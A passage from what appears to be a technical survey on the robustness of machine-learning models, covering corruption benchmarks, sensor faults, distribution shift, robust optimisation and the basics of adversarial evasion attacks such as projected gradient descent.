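where x is a picture, y its correct label, f the model and c a corruption drawn from a set C with roughly its real-world frequency. This is corruption robustness as defined earlier, with the corrupted distribution now built from a list of named causes.

Their test set, ImageNet-C, starts from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It has fifteen types of corruption:

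- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption within a level, for example by generating a different fog pattern for each image.

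Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of pictures that a model gets wrong at severity s of corruption c, its Corruption Error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model ÷ the same sum for AlexNet.

The mean Corruption Error is the average over the fifteen types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, but most of its advantage came from being a better classifier in general. On clean pictures, ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors there, compared with about 77% as many on corrupted pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which subtracts each model's clean error first. By that measure, the newer networks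 had made almost no progress.

A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score measures how often the model's label changes from one frame to the next. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so a model that gives every frame in a sequence the same wrong label gets a perfect score.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, because the test is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a criticism that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, since it assumes that the model has no information about a corruption even after encountering it many times. A car that has driven through the same fog for an hour, for example, has thousands of foggy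 images it could use to adapt.

### A worked case: faulty sensors in forecasting

Windmann and colleagues apply the same method to forecasting, where a model predicts future sensor readings from past ones. Their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, uses four sets of hourly data: air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, and 862 road sensors around San Francisco. Every model receives 96 hours of readings and predicts either one quantity for the next 6 hours or all quantities for the next 96.

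The benchmark has eight fault scenarios. Four alter the recorded values (a constant offset, a weakened signal, noise, a single spike), two stretch or compress the timing, and two remove information (a sensor stuck at one value, or a gap in all the data). Write X for the window of past readings, Y for the future values and p for a scenario. The severity s runs from 0 to 1 and sets the strength of the fault on a straight line between two endpoints:

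θₚ(s) = θₚ(min) + s · (θₚ(max) − θₚ(min)).

The fault also depends on two more random draws, a mask M that marks the affected readings and Z, which holds any other random values. The fault turns X into a perturbed window X′ but leaves Y unchanged, because a faulty thermometer reading doesn't affect the temperature the transformer's oil will reach. The reading could affect that temperature if a controller responded to it by switching on a cooling fan, so the benchmark excludes such cases.

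In the noise scenario the endpoints are 0 and 1, so the strength is simply s, and

X′ = X + s · (M ⊙ Z).

Here Z contains independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so readings outside the mask receive no noise. Windmann and colleagues first rescale every channel (one sensor's series of readings) by its standard deviation in the training data, so a strength of 1 adds noise as large as the channel's ordinary variation.

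Severity also decides how many channels suffer. With seven channels, as in the transformer data, the rule gives 1 + ⌊3s⌋ for any s above 0, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At s = 0.5, noise of half the ordinary variation hits two randomly chosen channels for the whole 96 hours, which is 192 of the 672 readings. The test draws a new s between 0 and 1 for every window, with all values equally likely, and compares the model's average squared error with and without the fault:

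Dₚ = error under scenario p ÷ clean error.

A value of 2 means that the fault doubles the error. The headline score is the largest of the eight ratios.

For a forecaster that only copies past readings forward, one can work out the effect of the noise by hand. Noise of strength s adds s² to the expected squared error whenever it hits the channel in question. The chance of that is 1/7 for s below 1/3, 2/7 for s between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3/7 above. Averaging over s gives

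(1/7)∫s² ds from 0 to 1/3 + (2/7)∫s² ds from 1/3 to 2/3 + (3/7)∫s² ds from 2/3 to 1 = 8/63 ≈ 0.127.

Windmann and colleagues used such a forecaster to predict the transformer's oil temperature over the next six hours, and its clean error was 0.021. The calculation gives an error of 0.148 under noise, and they measured 0.160, about 7.5 times the clean error. When the same kind of forecaster predicts all seven channels for 96 hours, its clean error is 0.634. The noise again adds about 0.127, but the noisy error is only 1.2 times the clean error. A large ratio of noisy to clean error may therefore reflect how easy the clean task was as much as the model's weakness.

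These are the results on the harder task, all seven channels for 96 hours:

| Forecaster | Clean error | Error in its worst scenario | Ratio | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous day | 0.634 | 0.817 | 1.29 | Missing data |
| DLinear (linear model) | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.25 | Stuck sensor |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.664 | 0.707 | 1.06 | Missing data |
| PatchTST (transformer network) | 0.431 | 0.566 | 1.31 | Stuck sensor |
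| Chronos-2 (general pretrained model) | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.45 | Stuck sensor |

PatchTST is the most accurate on clean data, and DLinear has the lowest error when sensors fail. GRU has by far the best ratio, but its forecasts with faulty sensors are worse than PatchTST's. Chronos-2, a 2025 model trained on many kinds of series so that it can forecast new ones without further training, loses the most accuracy when sensors fail. It also had the largest ratio on the road data, and on the air-quality and turbine data it did no better with clean readings than repeating the last value.

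The most damaging type of fault depends on the task. Noise tended to be most harmful in the air-quality and turbine forecasts, while stuck sensors and missing data were most harmful on the transformer and road data. When Windmann and colleagues narrowed the 96-hour transformer task to oil temperature alone, the worst scenario for every forecaster changed from missing information to altered values. A factory that relies on a list of dangerous faults from a different forecasting task could therefore easily prepare for the wrong fault.

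### Vehicle cameras and robots

A fault's effect on a model can be very different from its effect on a person. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated camera failures in 130 settings on street photographs from Karlsruhe and ran six object detectors on them. They scored each detector's ability to find cars by average precision, which is highest when a detector finds every car and reports no false ones. Scattering 500 dead pixels over a picture lowered the score by at most about four points. Turning off the correction for chromatic aberration lowered scores far more. At this fault's strongest setting, with some blur, the score of one detector, FastBox, fell from 87% to under 1%. With heavy blur alone, no detector scored above 60%, though a person could still make out the cars.

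They also tested 17 of the failures in a driving simulator, with 150 drives for each. A different model, trained on examples that included blur, noise and missing pixels, steered the car. The car had four collisions with clean pictures, five with one dead pixel and six with faint stripes. It finished some drives even with completely black pictures, because the road was straight and nothing stood in the way. A tester who recorded only whether the car arrived would have counted those drives as successes.

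These detectors are several years old, but current models also fail on ordinary corruptions. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent robot models on 40 simulated tasks, with 22 perturbations at three levels of severity. They group the perturbations by where each enters the system: ten affect vision, four the written instruction, three the robot's measurements of its own position, three the commands to its motors, and two the surrounding scene. This grouping does not depend on intent, and it shows engineers which part to examine. Strictly, only changes to images, instructions and position readings are input perturbations, since a delayed motor command does its damage after the model has produced its output.

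The models completed 79% to 97% of the tasks with clean inputs, but 40% to 63% on average across all perturbations. Blur affected the models especially unevenly. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its clean success rate under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium and 2.2% under strong, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three levels. Averaged over severities, UniVLA kept more than half its success under Gaussian noise and almost none under motion blur. π0.5, the best model overall, kept 77% under changed brightness and 34% under either kind of blur. A model that withstands one corruption at full strength may therefore fail on another that looks no worse, and an average over corruptions can hide such failures.

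Errors outside the camera can also reduce performance. Small errors in the robot's estimate of its gripper's position reduced success to 39% of the clean rate on average, compared with 46% for motion blur.

### Typing errors, transcripts and rewording

Text can also pick up errors before it reaches a model. A person may mistype it, or a speech recogniser may transcribe it incorrectly from speech in a noisy room. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that speech researchers had concentrated on street noise, background chatter and wind rather than on worst-case attacks, because these problems were widespread and still unsolved.

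Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but the smallest change to text is a whole character. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the typo "stpo" may become two or three unfamiliar tokens where "stop" was one familiar one. Most people would still read it as "stop". Other small errors change the meaning, as when a nurse says "fifteen milligrams" and background noise causes a speech recogniser to transcribe "fifty". If the system under test includes the recogniser, the noise is an input perturbation and the correct answer is still fifteen. If the system is only the language model that reads the transcript, "fifty" is a valid input with a different correct answer, and giving that answer is not a model error.

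Chen and colleagues' instruction tests raise a similar problem. They include rewordings, typing and transcription errors, ambiguous instructions, and distracting extra content. When an instruction is ambiguous, the tests still score the robot against the original goal, which even a person might be unable to guess. Distracting content affected the models most unevenly. At the mildest level, two of the seven models kept less than 2% of their success, while the other five kept between 60% and 73%.

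Harmless rewording appears to lower success much more in some tests than in others. OpenVLA-OFT kept only about two-thirds of its success under Chen and colleagues' other changes to instructions. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the same model completed 94.6% of tasks with reworded instructions and 97.1% with the original ones. The tasks and wordings differ, so neither figure is a general property of the model. High scores may also occur because a model ignores its instructions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes policies that made nearly the same movements when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction.

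For general-purpose language models, the most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and across the variants, those five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

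Part of that drop would occur even if the wording made no difference, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 88.5% of the time. The exam also tests more than rewording, since a variant with different objects may have a different correct answer. Its error rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The result still matters for anyone who wants to run a model unattended, because the models could answer these questions but did not do so reliably. About 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images.

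### What these tests assume, and when the assumptions fail

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, recommend that threat models cover noise and shifted inputs as well as an attacker's goals and knowledge. For natural perturbations, this usually means assuming that they are not designed using knowledge of the model, that engineers can estimate how often they occur, and that separate devices fail independently.

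Fog forms independently of the model, but other natural disturbances can depend on what the model does. For example, a model that moves a robot's arm abruptly causes more blur in the images from its wrist camera than one that moves the arm smoothly. Data recorded with the smooth model would therefore underestimate the blur in the abrupt model's images. Even fog is no longer independent of the model when a person chooses the moment, as when a fraudster waits for fog.

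Data on how often faults occur are often missing. Ceccarelli and Secci could not give their camera failures credible risk ratings because they had no reference data on the frequency of each one. ImageNet-C gives every corruption and severity equal weight, and Windmann and colleagues warn that their own severity levels do not represent how often faults occur in the field. Suppose a model's error rates at five levels of fog are 10%, 12%, 20%, 40% and 68%. With equal weights, the average error rate is 30%. If 90% of the fog on a route is level one, 8% is level two and 2% is level three, the average is about 10%. Changing the weights could also change which of two models ranks higher.

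The rates of rare faults are even harder to estimate. If a fleet drives 3,000 hours without a certain fault, and the fault occurs at a constant rate, engineers can be 95% confident only that it happens less often than about once per 1,000 hours. The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for equipment that wears out.

Faults in different devices are not independent when they share a cause. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery disturbed every temperature sensor at once. A faulty software update could similarly disturb all the cameras on a car. When Ceccarelli and Secci tested detectors that use two cameras, they put the fault in only one camera, and the detectors withstood lens flare comparatively well. That result does not show how the detectors would perform when a low sun dazzles both cameras.

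Take the foggy junction from earlier, with fog 2% of the time and a camera that misses the sign on 15% of approaches in fog, 1% in clear air and 1.28% overall. If three such cameras failed independently, all three would miss the sign with probability

0.0128³ ≈ 0.0000021,

or about once in 480,000 approaches. But they are all in the same fog. Even if their errors are unrelated once the weather is given, the probability is

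0.02 × 0.15³ + 0.98 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.000068,

or about once in 15,000, which is 33 times as often. A dense bank that blinds every camera is worse again. If one lies over the junction 0.1% of the time, the cameras will all miss the sign on at least one approach in 1,000, however many of them the car carries.

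## Distribution shift

A distribution shift, such as a move to a country with a different stop sign, changes how often each kind of input occurs, or how often each input goes with each label. No single picture need be damaged, and every picture in the new population may be one that could have appeared in training, only less often. A tester can study a corruption by adding fog to a single picture and comparing the model's answers before and after, but this method doesn't work for a distribution shift.

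### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for an input, y for its correct label, and p(x, y) for how often the two occur together. One can split this joint distribution in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input, p(y) is the frequency of each label, and the bar means "given", so p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input. The common names for shifts depend on which part changes.

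In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a model misreads 2% of signs by day and 20% at night. A fleet that does 10% of its driving at night has an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A delivery company that uses the same model but does half its driving at night has an error rate of 11%.

In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes rarer, but the scans of people who have it look as they always did. Take a model that flags 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, and give it 10,000 patients:

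| | 10% of patients ill | 1% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 900 ÷ 1,350 = 67% | 90 ÷ 585 = 15% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

Precision, here the share of flagged patients who are ill, falls from 67% to 15%, although neither the model nor the images have changed. Accuracy rises slightly, so a hospital that tracks only accuracy would miss the drop. Engineers who know how common the disease now is can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. The overall odds of illness have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, so the odds for a flagged patient fall from 2:1 to 2:11, a probability of 15%.

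In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes because the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, and 15% of a clinic's patients have readings from 130 to 139. A model that learned the old threshold is now wrong about those 15%, though their readings are the same. This is not an input perturbation, since the correct answer has changed, and the model fails because it still gives the old answers.

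Authors use these names differently. Ferreira and colleagues count both sensor faults and bad weather as covariate shift, and use "semantic shift" for familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures were taken in summer. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) starts from p(y) and p(x | y), and calls a change in p(x | y) a mechanism shift. Fog is a covariate shift in the first scheme and a mechanism shift in the second, because it changes both how pictures look overall and how pictures of stop signs look.

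### Where shifts come from

Using a model in a new place is a common cause of distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents a collection of datasets with real shifts. It mentions a tool for assessing criminal risk that was trained on several hundred defendants in Ohio and later used throughout the United States. New equipment can have a similar effect even when the location stays the same. The paper cites a hospital model that performed worse after a switch between two electronic health record systems.

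Populations also change over time. The COVID-19 epidemic altered the mix of chest X-rays that hospitals took, and Ben Braiek and Khomh cite two other examples, the evolution of viruses and changes in who the patients are.

A model's own outputs can also cause a shift. For example, a hospital model might flag 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, 60 of whom would do so without extra care. Nurses give all 100 extra care, which prevents 40 of the 60 cases. In the records, only 20 flagged patients deteriorated, so the model appears to have raised 80 false alarms. If developers retrain it on these records, the new model will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. If the ward reserves extra care for patients above 30%, these patients no longer get it, and 60 in 100 deteriorate again. The first model caused a concept shift because nurses acted on its predictions and changed the outcomes. Developers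 cannot detect this from the outcomes alone, so the hospital also has to record who received extra care.

Feedback can change the inputs as well, as when loan applicants learn a lender's cutoff and rearrange their accounts to pass it.

### How much accuracy real shifts cost

Koh and colleagues describe a population as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries:

p(x, y) = w₁p₁(x, y) + w₂p₂(x, y) + … ,

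where p₁ is the distribution within domain 1 and w₁ is that domain's share of the data. A shift changes the shares. In domain generalisation, the domains in the test had a share of zero in training, as with a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every test domain was present in training but the proportions differ, and the score is usually the one for the worst-served domain.

WILDS contains ten datasets, and models trained with standard methods did worse under distribution shift on all of them. Six of the results follow, and higher scores are better. Macro F1 combines precision and recall, and gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

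| Task | Shift | Score without shift | Score with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a wildlife photo (macro F1) | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find heads of wheat in photos of fields (accuracy) | From Europe to North America | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Recognise toxic comments (accuracy) | Worst-served demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
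| Classify land use from satellite pictures (accuracy) | Later years, worst-served region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Complete computer code (accuracy on method and class names) | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A model may score lower in a new place because of the shift or simply because the new pictures are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and dense wheat is hard for any model to count. To separate these causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat model on a mixture that included North American pictures and tested both models on North American pictures. The second model scored 63.3, as shown in the table, which is 13.7 points higher than the first, so the gap comes from the shift.

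The same check gave the opposite result on records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training models specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not help. Black and Hispanic pedestrians, for whom the model did worst, made up over 90% of the stops, so the model had plenty of training examples for them. Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing had made the records of their stops noisier.

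Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell sharply, so these drops are not typical of shifts in general. They left out others, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different locations, because the shift did little harm. Accuracy can also differ a lot between new places. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the standard training for the tumour task and obtained 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals, 78.7% at one new hospital and 67.3% at another, so testing at only one new hospital would have given a poor estimate of accuracy at the other.

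Shifts can also compound. On the satellite pictures, the gap between regions appeared only when the test pictures also came from later years, so testing either change alone would not have revealed it.

### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether artificial corruptions can stand in for real shifts, which take a lot of work to collect. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. The natural shifts use unmodified pictures, including those in ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers made by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The artificial shifts include noise, blur, simulated weather and attacks that change pixels slightly.

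Comparing models fairly is harder than it looks. In one of their examples, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points where A loses 5. Taori and colleagues compare each model with what one would expect from its standard accuracy. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

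where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the standard and shifted tests. The function β gives the usual shifted accuracy of models with that standard accuracy, and comes from a line fitted to 78 models that had no special training for robustness. If such models usually score 68% after the shift when their standard accuracy is 80%, and 80% when it is 90%, then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4.

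A method with positive effective robustness may still not be worth using, because it may lower accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. Models trained against small attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one test of neighbouring video frames. But their relative robustness, measured on one common network, averaged −8.5 points, so the ordinary version was more accurate on these frames on average.

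Robustness to artificial changes barely predicted robustness to ImageNetV2. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changed brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them did not produce much effective robustness. An engineer who wants to know how well a camera system will work in another country therefore needs to test it on images taken there.

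Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Quantity alone was not enough, since one model trained on 300 times the usual number of images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### Models trained on the web

Developers have since trained models on far more varied data. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, on hundreds of millions of examples from the web. CLIP did unusually well on sketches and paintings, which models trained on photographs had handled poorly. It may cope well with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, or its training data may have included similar sketches and paintings.

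Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings, paintings and similar renditions comes from having seen such pictures in training. They built a classifier to tell photographs from renditions and applied it to 200 million web pictures, of which at least 16 million were renditions. They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million pictures drawn at random from the whole collection. On photographs, the photograph-only model scored 39.7% and the other 37.0%. On renditions, the photograph-only model scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs in the first training set with renditions, the score on renditions rose to 40.8%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from having renditions in the training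 data, so sketches are hardly a distribution shift for a model trained on the web.

The same problem affects older corruption benchmarks, because blurred and badly compressed pictures are common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 models and 19 people on them. One large model correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures, but 88.2% of those covered by a checkerboard of light and dark squares, 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of those covered with image patches. However, the best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, which suggests that some of the progress is real, even if much of the success on older tests came from familiarity with their distortions.

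In medicine, large models are still affected by differences between hospitals. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten models trained on large numbers of tissue images. The models' internal representations could be used to predict which hospital an image came from more accurately than the type of cancer. When the models mistook one cancer for another, the cause tended to be images of the other cancer from the same hospital, which may have been stained in the same way.

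*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found a related effect with blood-cell images from different scanners. Training on images from a scanner raised the macro F1 on that scanner by 0.06 to 0.13 more than training on other scanners did. Someone who doesn't know which scanners supplied the training data could mistake this gain for general robustness. Effective robustness was not a useful measure here because all the models scored between 98% and 99.7% on familiar images, a range too narrow to fit a reliable line.

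Large-scale training has improved scores on new cameras in the WILDS wildlife task. The standard model of 2020 scored 31.0 on new cameras and 47.0 on familiar ones. In *Proposal2Adapter* (2026), a CLIP model with ordinary further training on the task scored 35.2 on new cameras, and a method that adapts the model to each new camera from a few pictures scored 39.2. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that without further training, CLIP's scores are consistently low on the wildlife and satellite tasks.

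Recent work also questions the linear relationship between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy after a shift, on which effective robustness relies. Researchers often welcome this relationship because it means that models that do better on the standard test also do better after a shift. It may not hold when models rely on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that takes any animal on green grass for a cow because its training pictures showed cows in pastures and camels in deserts.

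A model's average accuracy on a shifted test can hide its reliance on a spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass. Suppose the test has 600 ordinary pictures and 400 of cows on sand. A weaker model gets 70% of the ordinary pictures and 50% of the cows on sand right, or 62% overall. A stronger model that relies more on grass gets 90% and 35%, or 68% overall. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of pictures like the cows on sand. They found groups, some with more than half of the shifted test set, in which models with higher standard accuracy had lower accuracy after the shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most leading benchmarks do not include the harmful changes in spurious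 correlations. If so, a good score on them is weak evidence that a model will work where cows stand on sand.

### Whether an attack is a distribution shift

*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial perturbation as one of three main kinds of distribution shift. Ben Braiek and Khomh also class attacks as shifts, describing them as deliberate and non-random, but Ferreira and colleagues keep attacks in a separate category.

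The wider usage is mathematically sound for a fixed attack method. A program that alters pictures by a set rule turns the clean distribution p into a new distribution, p′. If a share λ of inputs has passed through the program, the model receives the mixture (1 − λ)p + λp′. This has the same form as the mixture of hospitals or countries in WILDS, so engineers can sample from it in the same way. Average accuracy is a poor measure of security because rare attacks barely change it. By the same formula, a model that is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 30% of attacked ones has an overall accuracy of 94.35% when attacks make up 1% of inputs.

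Some attacks consist only of a distribution shift. A fraudster who waits for fog before staging a collision alters no images and changes only the share of approaches that happen in fog.

Distributionally robust optimisation builds on this view. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training distribution. The robust version minimises the error on the worst distribution in a permitted set U:

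minimise over models f: the maximum over Q in U of E[loss of f on (x, y) drawn from Q].

The loss measures how wrong an answer is, and E is its average. We treat nature as an opponent who chooses the distribution Q after seeing the model, and U limits that choice.

The model that errs on 2% of signs by day and 20% at night has an overall error rate of 3.8% when 10% of driving is at night. An alternative that errs on 5% by day and 9% at night has a rate of 5.4%, so ordinary training favours the first. If the opponent is allowed to raise the share of night driving to 50%, the rates become 11% and 7%, and the robust method picks the second. However, the second makes more errors than the first in any fleet that does less than about 21% of its driving at night.

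The formula also covers small changes to pixels. If the opponent may change each image by at most ε, the worst distribution consists of the most damaging permitted version of every image, the case that adversarial robustness measures. The same kind of calculation therefore applies to both weather and attackers, with different sets U.

The results depend largely on whether U contains the shift that actually happens. Koh and colleagues tested a version called Group DRO, which concentrates on the training domain with the highest loss. It raised accuracy on toxic comments for the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%, but scored lower than ordinary training on tumours (68.4% against 70.3%) and wildlife (23.9 against 31.0). The training data included all the demographic groups but not the new hospital or the new cameras, and giving more weight to old hospitals does not add images from a new one.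 *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) allows for a wider range of plausible target populations, and reports large gains over ordinary training on test sets with misleading backgrounds or other spurious cues. *CoDA* (2026) provides a worst-case test without an attacker by searching for damaging combinations of changes to medical images, using only changes that could plausibly occur in a clinic.

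Preparing for the worst mix of natural conditions ignores any records of how common each condition is, so it may reduce accuracy unnecessarily. The worst-case assumption suits an attacker better, but the formula does not specify what the attacker can learn about the model or the resources each attempt requires, so the set U has to reflect both.

Treating an attack as a fixed distribution leaves out the attacker's response to a new model. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets that Taori and colleagues used, contains labelled pictures from the web, selected because one network, ResNet-50, got them wrong. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The pictures were hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker models, so switching to a more accurate model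 removed much of the problem. But an attacker could repeat the selection against the new model and obtain a new set of pictures.

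## Deliberate evasion: the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes

Attackers pose a different problem from fog or a move to another country because they can search each new model for inputs that cause errors. The difficulty of this search depends on which error the attacker wants, what they know about the model and what they can change. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems describes attackers in these terms. It covers predictive models, such as classifiers, separately from generative models, which produce text, images or other content.

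### Goals, stages and capabilities

NIST's three goals for attacks on predictive models match the violations in earlier attack taxonomies: wrong outputs (integrity), disrupted service (availability) and leaked information (privacy). Evasion attacks aim at wrong outputs, but an input can also do damage when the model's answer is correct. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model use far more time or power than usual. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres in two seconds, so a correct reading of a stop sign that arrives two seconds late may be useless, even though it would count as correct in an accuracy test.

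An attacker who wants wrong outputs may need one particular error (a targeted attack, in the newer sense of the word) or may accept any error (an untargeted attack). Suppose a model gives a picture of a stop sign a score of 8.0 for "stop", 7.6 for "give way" and 3.1 for "speed limit". An untargeted attacker has to close a gap of 0.4, while one who wants "speed limit" has to close one of 4.9, which is usually harder. The easier attack may achieve little, because a car that classifies the sign as "give way" still slows down and checks for traffic.

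The taxonomy also records the stages of the model's life cycle at which the attacker needs access. Evasion requires access only after deployment, whereas a backdoor attack also requires it during training.

NIST also names six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs to the finished model. The fifth, query access, means sending inputs to the model and seeing its outputs. The sixth, the label limit, is a restriction that prevents a poisoner from choosing the labels of the training examples. For evasion, control of the inputs and query access matter most. A customer of an online image-recognition service has both, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls part of the camera's input without ever seeing the model's output.

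### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. NIST's definition includes knowledge of any defences, so it covers adaptive attacks. Researchers make this very strong assumption mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and works through the same interface as ordinary users. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or have data similar to the training data.

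An attacker can gain knowledge over time. By sending a model many queries, an attacker may be able to build a working copy and then study it as a white box. A company can also reveal this knowledge by selling its product. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) discusses an antivirus program that researchers evaded after taking apart a copy. Anyone could have done the same, because the company sold the program to home users.

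More knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, since the attacker can ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues use this to check published results. If a defence appears to withstand white-box attacks better than black-box ones, the white-box search was probably poor.

### Following the gradient

Let x be a clean picture, y its correct label and L(x, y) the model's loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. An untargeted attacker with a perturbation budget ε looks for the change δ that solves

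maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. No simple formula gives the best δ for a large network. But a white-box attacker can compute the gradient, a list that shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, except that it adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, while the attacker adjusts the pixels to raise it.

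The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))].

- xₜ is the picture after t steps, starting from the clean picture or a random point near it.
- ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
- sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so only its direction counts.
- α is the step size, the amount by which each pixel value moves.
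- Π is the projection, which returns the nearest permitted picture. If no pixel may change by more than ε, it pulls any pixel that has gone further back to the limit.

For a targeted attack, y becomes the label the attacker wants, and the plus sign becomes a minus because the attack must lower the loss for that label.

This example uses a picture with two pixels, both with brightness 0.50. The attacker has a budget of 0.10 per pixel and a step size of 0.06. The gradients below are invented.

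| Step | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, −0.5) | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 2 | (1.0, −3.0) | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.66, 0.46) | (0.60, 0.46) |

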